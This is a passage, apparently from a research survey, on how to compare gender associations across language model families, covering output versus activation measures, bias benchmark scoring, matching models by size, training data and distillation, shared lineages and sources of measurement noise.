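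Some prompts brought the stereotyped output back, raising polarisation to 0.39, and removing the gender direction then reduced it to 0.11. Fine-tuning lowered polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 when Llama wrote short texts for English learners, but it had no such effect on bedtime stories. Companies train their models for longer and with other methods, so the internal associations in a proprietary model may have changed either more or less than they did here.

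Llama before and after fine-tuning is thus a case of different outputs with similar activations. The opposite is possible as well. Suppose that the outputs of two models rank occupations identically, and that each model's latent scores have a rank correlation of r with its own output. The lowest possible profile agreement between the models is then

2r² − 1

If r is 0.9, profile agreement could be as low as 0.62, and if r is 0.7, it could be slightly below zero. Two findings suggest that r is sometimes well below 1. An and colleagues' internal measure did not detect a bias in predictions about nurses, and in Marin-Llobet and colleagues' study, florists had female-leaning activations but the models usually guessed "male". Similar outputs from Claude and Llama would therefore not establish that their activations are similar.

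### Gendered phrases in ten models

Bolzoni and Capraro tested ten models from nine vendors, released between April 2025 and June 2026. They gave each model 40 phrases that a child might write and asked it to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. Half of the phrases were feminine, such as one about a favourite doll, and half were masculine, such as one about a favourite action figure. As a control, three phrases in each half stated the writer's gender. The researchers gave each model every phrase ten times and coded "girl" as 1, "boy" as 0 and non-binary as 0.5.

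They report how far the answers departed from the stereotype for each kind of phrase. The table converts these figures into average answers, where 1 would mean a girl in every answer. The average of the two columns is the model's default, and the difference between them measures how strongly it separates feminine from masculine phrases.

| Model | Feminine phrases | Masculine phrases | Average | Difference |
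|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
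| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

Bolzoni and Capraro conclude that gender bias differs greatly between models, and that some behave in opposite ways. This conclusion is about which gender a model assigned phrases to more often overall. Mistral and Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned more phrases to girls, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen assigned more to boys, and the other five had no significant asymmetry. All ten models, however, assigned feminine phrases mostly to girls and masculine phrases mostly to boys, and the difference ranged from 0.45 to 0.84.

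Some of the apparent variation may be chance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the asymmetry was no longer significant once the researchers left out the control phrases. Fable 5, also a Claude model, had almost no asymmetry, but the gap between the two is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The gap between Gemini and Mistral is about 4.6 times its standard error and is much harder to attribute to chance. The published averages also combine all the phrases on each side, so they can't show whether two models rank individual phrases in the same order. Bolzoni and Capraro have released the data for each phrase, so anyone could calculate how closely the ten models' outputs agree.

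In a second test, each model rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Llama 4 Scout and Copilot answered 1 every time, and DeepSeek answered 7 every time. All three have a gender gap of zero, even though DeepSeek's answers were the opposite of the others'. GPT-5.5 gave torture an average rating of 1.22 for a woman and 5.44 for a man. Copilot also uses a model from the GPT-5 family but showed no gap. The cause may be the model version, hidden instructions or another part of the product, and the answers alone don't show which.

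### How the question changes the result

The form of the question can matter more than the choice of model. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually performs 22 occupations and household tasks. They also tested eight models, of which only GPT-5.1 is proprietary. When asked the survey question directly, the five general-purpose models gave answers that correlated with the survey responses at 0.81 on average.

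Kazemi and colleagues also had the models write texts such as film and podcast scripts about a person in each role, without mentioning gender. Across all eight models, the correlation with the survey fell by about 0.23. On a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), scores moved 0.72 toward the male end, more than the difference between any two models. The shift was significant in six models, where it ranged from 0.52 to 1.09. Part of the shift comes from scoring, because a script has a male or female protagonist while a survey answer can fall in between. When the researchers reduced both measures to three values, about three quarters of the shift remained.

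The shift toward men also depended on the prompt's language. It was large in several local languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant when the researchers asked about India, Kenya or Nigeria in English. Models from two companies could therefore appear consistent in English-language tests but differ in Hindi. Kazemi and colleagues also cite earlier studies of Western settings in which models' stories included more women than men, so a shift toward men isn't a general property of stories written by language models.

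#### Answers that avoid the question

Many chat models decline to assign a gender, which complicates comparisons of output. Suppose one model writes 40 female, 10 male and 10 neutral continuations for "nurse", and another writes 8, 2 and 50. Four out of five gendered continuations are female for both models, but Bouchouchi and colleagues' formula gives a bias of 0.50 for the first and 0.10 for the second. Leaving out neutral text gives 0.60 for both, though the second estimate is then based on only ten continuations. Researchers who compare families should report both the share of neutral answers and the gender bias among the rest.

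Jeong and colleagues encountered this problem in the largest of these comparisons, which covers 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families. They compared the models' bias profiles, meaning the patterns of answers and refusals as well as overall scores. BBQ, one of their benchmarks, offers "unknown" as an answer. For questions without enough information, its bias score is

score = (1 − share answered "unknown") × (2 × stereotyped share of the other answers − 1)

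The published scores multiply this by 100. If 90% of a model's answers other than "unknown" are stereotyped, the score is 40 when the model answers "unknown" half of the time, but only 4 when it does so 95% of the time. A score near zero may therefore mean that the model has no lean or that its answers rarely show one.

To separate these possibilities, Jeong and colleagues also used UnQover, a benchmark whose questions offer two answers and no "unknown" option. GPT-4o mini often chose "unknown" on BBQ but favored female answers on UnQover. Several small instruct models that abstained on BBQ showed stereotyped preferences when they had to choose. Some models refused even then, so a forced choice doesn't always reveal a preference.

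On ambiguous BBQ questions, the average scores were 0.21 for GPT-5 mini, 0.47 for GPT-4o mini and 0.07 for the instruct version of Gemma 3 27B. These averages combine several kinds of bias, and positive and negative values can cancel out, so the small differences between them are weak evidence about gender. Jeong and colleagues treat all comparisons between vendors as descriptive because the models differ in architecture, data and training.

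### Abstract words, and what "GPT4" means in one comparison

*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, November 2026) might seem to have measured gender associations inside a proprietary language model. Guilbeault and Desikan scored about 100,000 English words and phrases along a gender direction in twelve models. They estimated the direction from the mean difference of five word pairs, such as "man" and "woman", and compared the scores with people's ratings of how concrete each term is. More abstract terms tended to score as more male in all twelve models, with correlations between maleness and concreteness that averaged −0.174 and ranged from −0.233 to −0.066.

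The model labeled "GPT4" in the figures, with a correlation of −0.165, is text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI embedding model separate from GPT-4. The result therefore doesn't describe the activations of GPT-4 or any chat model. It is the only closed model of the twelve, none of which is a current chat model. The others are four sets of fixed word vectors, three open-weight embedding models, and BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For GPT-2, Guilbeault and Desikan used only the vectors that enter the first layer.

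The correlation with concreteness has the same sign in models of very different design, which is still informative, but it is weak evidence that the models agree on individual words. At a correlation of −0.174, concreteness accounts for only about 3% of the variance in gender scores. If two models both had this correlation, the correlation between their gender scores could be anywhere from −0.94 to 1. Calculating profile agreement for each of the 66 pairs of models would be a much better test, and the study has the scores needed to do it.

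Guilbeault and Desikan included a proprietary chat model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by analyzing its output. In an existing dataset, Claude, Llama 3 and Mistral had each listed the first three words that came to mind for more than 10,000 cue words. The researchers scored the gender of those responses with each of their twelve models. Responses to more abstract cues scored as more male, with average correlations between cue concreteness and response maleness of −0.22 for Llama 3, −0.18 for Claude, −0.14 for Mistral and −0.18 for human participants. Claude's scores depend on both its choice of words and the associations in the model that scored them. When OpenAI's embedding model did the scoring, Claude's correlation was −0.28, compared with its average of −0.18.

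*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* proposes free associations as a substitute for activations, by analogy with the indirect tests that psychologists use to study people. Researchers could test this idea in Llama and Mistral by comparing the free associations for each occupation with its latent gender score. If the two agreed closely in several model families, Claude's free associations would be better evidence about its activations, although Claude could still be an exception.

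### Open-weight models from the same companies

Applying activation measurements from Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, to Gemini, its closed one, is risky because Jeong and colleagues found that the two families' outputs differ. On BBQ questions that contain enough information for a definite answer, the larger Gemma 3 instruct models did well, but Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 abstained so often that their accuracy was similar to that of GPT-2 and of Llama models without instruction training. On ambiguous questions, Gemini 2.0 had an average score of −4.17, a slight lean against stereotypes, compared with 0.07 for Gemma 3 27B.

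An open model released years earlier is also a poor guide to its developer's current products, at least in output. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, averaged 72.43 on the ambiguous questions, while GPT-5 mini averaged 0.21.

These differences in output don't prove that the activations differ. Gemini could encode occupations much as Gemma does but have learned to refuse more often. Something similar happened in Bouchouchi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, where Llama's output changed far more than its internal order. A gender profile from Gemma is best treated as a prediction about Gemini that only Google could check.

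### A developer's internal finding, tested in open models

Developers can read their own models' activations and sometimes publish what they find. The clearest recent precedent is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026), which studied emotion rather than gender and reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts. According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers had Claude write short stories about 171 emotions, ran the stories back through the model and recorded the activations. They then took the average activation for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions, much as researchers estimate a gender direction from a mean difference. The first principal component of the 171 resulting vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and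 the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how intense it is).

Outsiders couldn't check these numbers in Claude, but they could run the same procedure on other models. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) followed every step Anthropic had disclosed and changed only the model, to the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones to the same design. At layer 31 of 46, the depth that best matched Anthropic's description, the first component correlated with valence at 0.72. The second correlated with arousal at 0.67, but this held only with all 171 emotions and in late layers, so Hollowell didn't count it as replicated. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) extended the test to six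 versions of Gemma 2 and found valence correlations from 0.71 to 0.78.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test on two smaller instruct models from different developers, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The highest valence correlations at any layer were 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's figure, which comes from one layer. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero for the first half of the network and then rose steeply. In Gemma, with stories written by Apertus, it peaked early, fell to nearly zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only to about 0.2. Measuring only two thirds of the way through the network, as Anthropic did, would have shown little sign of valence in Gemma with those stories.

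The choice of stories affected arousal even more. In both models, the correlation was at least 0.41 with stories written by Gemma but no more than 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. A comparison of gender directions could have the same problem if each model wrote its own test sentences, because differences in the sentences would look like differences in the activations. Hollowell avoided this by having Claude write all the stories, as Anthropic had done, though the results then describe emotion as Claude portrays it. Details of the procedure can matter just as much. Hollowell cites an analysis in which such choices alone reduced the rank correlation between studies to between 0.02 and 0.03.

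A developer could report a gender finding in the same way, and outsiders could test it in Llama, Qwen and Gemma if they had the word pairs, the prompts, the layer and the token position. A successful replication would not by itself show that the models give similar scores to the same items. For example, valence in Claude and in Gemma 2 27B correlates with the same human ratings at 0.81 and 0.72, but given only those two figures, the correlation between the two models could be as low as 0.18. To measure profile agreement with a proprietary model, outsiders would need its score for each item. A table of latent gender scores for 50 occupations would be enough, and a developer could publish one without releasing any weights.

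## How to match models by size and training data

A fair comparison between families needs models of similar size, but the size in a model's name is only approximate. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) lists three models labelled "7B" that differ in their number of weights: Llama 2 has 6.7 billion, Mistral 7.3 billion and Gemma 8.5 billion. So the gemma-7b-it that Bouchouchi and colleagues tested is larger than the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they compared it with, which has 8.0 billion. The number of weights is also only one measure of size, and using another can change which models match.

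### What "similar size" can mean

Some of a model's weights are in its embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Many models have a second table of the same size for scoring the next token. According to Yahia and colleagues, Pythia 410M has only 302 million weights outside these tables, so the tables hold about a quarter of its weights. Two models with the same number of weights can also differ in shape, because one may have more layers and the other longer activation vectors (greater width).

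Other measures describe the training. A common estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training works out how to adjust the weights. Researchers can also set all of this aside and match models by their benchmark scores.

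The table compares five open-weight models labeled 7B to 9B. The compute column gives the formula's result using the total number of weights. The last column gives the average result on five groups of tasks that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran on twelve base models under the same conditions in *Olmo 3*. Ministral 3 was not one of the twelve.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Without embeddings (billions) | Layers | Width | Training tokens (trillions) | Compute (10²³ operations) | Benchmark average |
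|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 7.0 | 32 | 4,096 | 15 | 7.2 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 | 7.0 | 36 | 4,096 | 36 | 17.7 | 69.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8.5 | 7.4 | 34 | 4,096 | 1–3 | 0.5–1.5 | – |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7.3 | 6.5 | 32 | 4,096 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 | 8.3 | 42 | 3,584 | 8 | 4.4 | 61.7 |

The closest match for Llama 3.1 8B depends on the measure. Qwen3 8B is closest in number of weights, with or without embeddings. Olmo 3 7B is closest in shape, with the same number of layers and the same width. Gemma 2 9B is closest in training tokens and compute, although it has the most weights of the five models.

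Qwen3 8B took about 2.5 times as much compute to train as Llama and averages 14 points higher on the benchmarks. Most of that gap comes from mathematics (67.2 against 36.9) and code (46.1 against 21.2). Llama is slightly ahead on the group of benchmarks that test text completion and short answers, at 73.1 against 71.1. Gender associations probably depend more on ordinary language than on mathematics, so this group is a better basis for matching than the overall average.

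Matching models by shape makes their activations easier to compare, because the same relative depth falls on the same layer in both models and equal widths remove one of the corrections needed to compare signal strength. Capability is still worth checking, because Hu and colleagues found that a model's similarity to the most capable model in their set was more closely related to its general ability than to its size.

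#### Models that use only some of their weights

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion for any one token, with 8 of 128 experts active in each layer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the family's mixture-of-experts models perform about as well as its ordinary ("dense") models with five times as many active weights. Researchers could therefore match Qwen3-30B-A3B to a dense model of about 3 billion weights based on active weights, 15 billion based on performance, or 30 billion based on total weights.

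This problem is growing as developers adopt designs that use only some of a model's weights for each token. *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses only 6 billion of its 125 billion weights per token. Model names can also mislead. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists Qwen's Qwen4-35B-A3B at 57 billion weights, although the name suggests 35 billion.

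Some families have no model at the required size. Gemma 3 comes in versions with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, 2026), so a comparison with an 8B model has to use the 4B or 12B version, or go back to Gemma 2.

### What still differs at equal size

Vocabularies in the table range from about 100,000 tokens in Olmo 3 to 256,000 in Gemma 2. These differences affect how models split occupation names into tokens. They make training budgets harder to compare too, because a trillion tokens covers more text when the average token is longer.

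The training data also differs in language. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens cover 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 in Qwen2.5. The Qwen3 Technical Report doesn't give the share of English, so Qwen3 may exceed Llama by much less in English text than in total tokens.

Comparing base models removes most, but not all, of the effects of instruction training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in roughly the last 100 billion tokens of Olmo 3's general training, before any instruct version existed. Qwen3's developers added a stage of about 5 trillion tokens with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. An older base model such as Pythia had no stage like this. Instruction training seems to leave most gender associations in place, but researchers can no longer assume that a base model has seen only ordinary documents.

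For instruct models, comparing Tülu 3 8B with OLMo 2 7B Instruct changes the base model while holding this later training roughly constant. Tülu is the Allen Institute for AI's (Ai2) recipe for this training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) traces Tülu 3 8B to Llama 3.1, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) describes the OLMo 2 instruct models as products of Tülu recipes. Comparing Tülu 3 8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changes the later training while holding the base model constant.

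#### Small models with large teachers

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

L = Σ_w p_T(w) log [p_T(w) / p_S(w)]

where p_T(w) and p_S(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token w. Suppose that after a sentence about a nurse, the teacher gives "she" a probability of 0.7 and "he" 0.2. The student learns those proportions, whichever word actually came next in the text. Its gender associations may then say more about the teacher than about models of its own size.

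*Ministral 3* (2026) describes models made by cutting down a larger one. Mistral AI removed parts of Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion weights, to make a 14B model, and trained it to imitate the original. The developers then cut the 14B model down to 8B and repeated the training. To reduce the width from 5,120 to 4,096, they rotated the activation space and kept the directions with the most variance. A gender direction with little variance could lose part of its signal at that step, although the later training might restore it.

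Ministral 3 8B was trained on no more than 3 trillion tokens, at most a twelfth of Qwen3 8B's total, but it scored within a point of Qwen3 8B on three of five benchmarks and 4 to 5 points higher on the other two. The compute figure in the table omits the compute used to train the 24B model and to run it as a teacher. Running the teacher takes about 48 billion operations per token (two for each weight), nearly as many as the 51 billion needed to train the student.

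Other families use distillation at different stages of training. Google used it to pretrain Gemma 2 9B and all of Gemma 3. According to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), Meta pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion weights, using the output of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets. The same paper reports that Qwen3 8B learned from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, but only after pretraining. Its base version is therefore a better example of an 8B model than its instruct version. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that the lightweight versions of Qwen's vision-language models were also distilled from stronger models.

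### How size affects gender associations within a family

Pythia allows the cleanest available comparison of sizes, because EleutherAI trained every size on the same text for the same number of tokens. Yahia and colleagues tested it on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, after adjusting for length.

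On the 320 gender pairs, Pythia 1B scored 58.4%. Ten versions of Pythia 410M, which differed only in training seed, averaged 58.5%. But over all types of bias, the larger model scored 55.9% and none of the smaller ones exceeded 52.8%. A benchmark's total score can therefore rise with model size even if its gender score doesn't.

The gender score is not very sensitive, though. OLMo 2 1B scored 56.9% on the same pairs with random weights, before any training. Sentence length and how the tokenizer splits words probably explain some of the difference from 50%. A score of 50% is therefore not a reliable neutral point, and two models could learn gender associations of different strength and still get similar scores.

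Size can also affect a bias score because some smaller models can't answer the test questions properly. Yahia and colleagues ran BBQ, the multiple-choice benchmark, on OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights. The two smaller models strongly tended to choose certain answer letters, even after instruction training. BBQ spreads stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, so a model that always answers "A" gets a bias score near zero and would look less biased than a larger model whose answers depend on the question.

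Measuring activations avoids the problem with answer letters, but there is also little evidence on how model size affects those measurements. Pearman and colleagues found attention to stereotypes at similar relative depths in Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion weights. This locates the mechanism but doesn't show whether the two models score occupations alike.

The amount of training may matter less for gender than for mathematics. In OLMo 2 1B, the overall bias scores rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps (about 270 billion tokens, or 7% of pretraining) and then changed little. All five models in the table trained on at least a trillion tokens. If larger models behave the same way, the difference between 6 trillion tokens for Olmo 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen3 may have little effect on a comparison of their gender associations.

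### What developers disclose about training data

Matching by data is harder, because most developers of open-weight models don't release their training data. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the number of tokens, the number of languages and an outline of the three training stages, but outsiders can't check how often "nurse" occurs near "she" in the text. Ettinger and colleagues make a related complaint that the leading research on reinforcement learning builds on models whose developers haven't revealed the pretraining data.

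Llama and Qwen differ in their data, architecture and training recipe. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers need models whose developers changed one thing at a time.

### Twenty-five data recipes for one architecture

DataDecide, a suite from Ai2 and its collaborators, contains models trained on different data. Yahia and colleagues tested 25 of these models, all with about a billion weights, 16 layers and 100 billion training tokens. Their training sets include six well-known collections of text, versions of one collection with a source removed, mixtures of two collections, and versions that keep only the documents a quality filter ranks highest.

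The gender scores come from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar benchmark with 255 gender items. The table shows their spread over the 25 recipes.

| Benchmark | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 62.7% | 2.8 | 55.0% | 66.6% |
| StereoSet, gender | 67.3% | 1.7 | 64.3% | 69.8% |

All 25 models preferred the stereotyped sentence more often than not on both benchmarks. Yahia and colleagues conclude that different recipes largely preserve the same bias profile, meaning the pattern of scores across types of bias such as gender, race and disability, rather than across occupations. On CrowS-Pairs, the average score was 74.7% for disability and 43.1% for sexual orientation. Models trained with different recipes could have the same gender score and still prefer the stereotype on different sentences, so these results don't show that the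 models rank occupations alike. The weights are public, so anyone could measure the gender associations of occupations in all 25 models and compare the 300 pairs of models.

Removing Reddit from Ai2's Dolma 1.7 collection brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The race scores moved in opposite directions on the two benchmarks, and the overall scores hardly changed (from 56.2% to 56.3% on CrowS-Pairs and from 61.0% to 60.4% on StereoSet). Reddit may contribute to gender stereotypes, but each recipe had only one training run. The ten Pythia runs that differed only in seed had CrowS-Pairs gender scores up to 4.4 points apart, so a modest change after removing one source could be due to chance.

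Mixing two collections had a less predictable effect. The next table shows overall scores across all types of bias as the share of DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web collection, rises and the share of Dolma 1.7 falls.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

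Yahia and colleagues point to StereoSet, where the mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline scores higher than either collection alone, but on CrowS-Pairs the score rises steadily. StereoSet scores have a margin of error of about two points, so the peak at 75% is weak evidence that mixing itself strengthens bias. A safer conclusion is that researchers can't reliably estimate a mixture's score by averaging the scores of its parts.

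Quality filters sometimes had larger effects. Keeping the 10% of documents that one filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one web collection but lowered it by 1.9 for DCLM-Baseline. The largest effect came from another filter, which favours educational text. Keeping only the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline under this filter lowered the score from 59.2% to 52.0%. The StereoSet score changed by only 2 points, so the measured benefit of the educational filter depends on the benchmark. Two model families could differ because of their filters even if they started from the same web pages, and developers rarely publish their filters in full.

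### Word co-occurrence in the training text

Yahia and colleagues also tested a possible explanation for the similarity between recipes, which is that models learn stereotypes from how often words occur near each other. For each test sentence, they took the word for the person, u, and the word that completes the stereotype, v. They then counted how often the two occurred within 40 words of each other in a sample of the training text and computed the pointwise mutual information:

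PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ (c₄₀(u, v) + 1) M / ((c(u) + 1)(c(v) + 1)) ]

Here c₄₀(u, v) is the number of times u occurs with v nearby, c(u) and c(v) are the counts of u and v, and M is the number of words in the sample. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

Suppose that in a billion words, "girl" occurs 100,000 times, "gentle" 20,000 times and "tough" 40,000 times. If "gentle" occurs near "girl" 400 times and "tough" does so 200 times, their PMIs with "girl" are about 7.6 and 5.6. The difference of 2 means that, after adjusting for how common each word is, "gentle" occurs near "girl" four times as often as "tough" does.

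Yahia and colleagues measured the rank correlation between this difference and the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence in OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. Neither model showed a positive correlation before training, but both showed a consistently significant one from step 2,000 onward on both benchmarks. In OLMo 2, the correlation then stayed fairly stable, including through instruction training. It was also positive for most types of bias.

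This is good evidence that the stereotypes in a model's output follow the text it trained on, but it doesn't prove that co-occurrence is the cause. The model could be learning from other ways that sentences with "girl" near "gentle" convey the stereotype. If the developers of two model families release their training data, researchers can check whether occupations whose co-occurrence differs between the two datasets also have different latent gender scores in the two families.

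### Model suites for controlled comparisons

Several fully documented releases make it possible to vary one factor while holding most others constant.

| Models | What varies | What stays the same | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Size | Text and number of tokens | Released in 2023 and weak by current standards |
| Pythia 410M, ten runs | Training seed | Everything else | Only 410 million weights |
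| DataDecide 1B | Data recipe | Architecture and number of tokens | Only 100 billion training tokens |
| OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B | Training data | Layers, width and tokenizer | Attention and number of tokens also differ |
| Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B | Architecture | Developer and approximate size | One pair of models |
| Olmicro | Size | Type of architecture and three-stage recipe | Larger models train on more tokens |

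*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the release of OLMo 2 with its full training data, code and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 was released the same way. The 7B versions of both models have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Of the comparisons available at the size most studies use, this one comes closest to changing only the training data. However, Olmo 3 limits attention to the nearest 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers. This limit doesn't affect how the model processes a prompt as short as "My friend is a nurse", but it could have affected what the model learned during training.

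Olmo Hybrid replaces part of the usual transformer design. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compares Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3 7B at 30 matching points in training. The paper measures how well the models predict text, but researchers could also compute latent gender scores at the same 30 points.

The newest suite is Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026 as a modern counterpart to Pythia. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining data grows from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest, so the final models differ in both size and amount of training data. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens. Four fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent and carry a running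 summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier token. Results from Olmicro may therefore not apply to ordinary transformers such as Llama.

For comparisons between developers, Ettinger and colleagues also identify Marin (from Stanford) and Apertus as releases with documented data. Both have 8B versions, so with Olmo 3 7B there are three families whose training text outsiders can examine. The three models are also reasonably well matched in capability, averaging 56.8 (Marin), 51.5 (Apertus) and 60.5 (Olmo 3) on the five groups of tasks.

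### Why families are not independent samples

Models from different organisations can have similar training data. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that Olmo 3's pretraining data comes largely from the same types of source as other open recipes. An and colleagues chose models from four organisations because these probably trained their models differently, and took agreement between the models as a sign that the findings generalise. But if Llama and Qwen both learned from much the same web pages, similar gender scores would reflect the content of those pages, and a model trained on other text might score differently.

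Developers also train on text that models wrote. For Qwen3, Alibaba used Qwen2.5-VL to extract text from PDFs and Qwen2.5 to clean it up. It also had Qwen2.5 models write textbooks, questions and answers, and code. These sources supplied trillions of tokens. Gender associations in Qwen2.5 could pass this way to Qwen3 and to any other family trained on text from Qwen.

Some models with different names even share weights. NVIDIA made MN-Minitron-8B by pruning Mistral NeMo 12B (*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, 2024). *Coopshift* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B-Base as the starting point for another NVIDIA model, Nemotron-Cascade, and Mistral-7B as the starting point for Zephyr. The two NVIDIA models therefore come from different lineages. *Coopshift* groups the 21 checkpoints in its main set into seven lineages, and seven is the more meaningful sample size for a question about families.

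Marin-Llobet and colleagues' vision-language study has the same limitation. Two of its four models, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, come from Alibaba, so a pattern that appears in all four has been observed in models from only three developers.

#### Tracing a model's ancestry

Documentation is the easiest way to identify a model's parent, but it can be imprecise. *Coopshift* notes that the parent of one SmolLM2 release is listed as a long-context version instead of the published base model. When in doubt, researchers can compare weights, as Yahia and colleagues did to identify the parent of the OLMo 2 1B instruct model. The median cosine similarity between the instruct model's weight matrices and those of a checkpoint rose from 0.973 for a checkpoint early in the last stage of pretraining to 0.990 for one near the middle, and was highest for the final one.

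A high value is strong evidence of shared ancestry, but a value near zero doesn't rule it out. The comparison requires matrices of the same shape, so it can't be applied directly to MN-Minitron-8B and its parent, which is wider. Rotating the activation space, as Mistral AI did for Ministral 3, changes the weights without necessarily changing what the model computes. Distillation and shared training text leave no direct match in the weights.

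#### Correlated errors

Shared errors can show that models are similar even when their weights look unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also substantially higher for more accurate models, so matching families at a high level of capability may select models that already tend to agree.

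*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found strong correlations even between developers. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, whereas errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If n models have errors of equal size and an average correlation of r, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging

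n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. With an average correlation of 0.77, the three models count as about 1.2. Three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 would count as about 2.1.

These figures can't be applied directly to gender associations, for two reasons. An unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even between models with nothing else in common. And a latent gender score has no correct answer, so there is no error to measure. But if the gender scores of Llama, Qwen and Gemma depend on shared sources to even roughly the same degree, agreement among the three families provides little more evidence about language models in general than a result from one family.

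## Where the noise comes from

Noise usually makes two association profiles differ even where the models have learned the same associations. Shared training text can have the opposite effect, making model families look more alike than independently built models would. Some of the noise enters when developers train the models, and the rest when researchers measure the associations.

Averaging over more occupations reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose each occupation's score has a random error of about 1, and one model's tokenizer splits some occupation names in a way that lowers their scores by 0.5. Over ten such names, the average has a random error of about 0.3, so the shift is hard to see. Over 1,000 such names, the random error falls to about 0.03, but the shift is still 0.5.

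Whether an error counts as random also depends on what researchers can repeat. The effects of the training seed vary randomly across training runs, but Meta released only one run of Llama 3.1 8B, so every measurement of that model contains the same chance deviation. Adding occupations or prompts gives a more precise profile of that run but doesn't show what another run would have looked like.

### The training run

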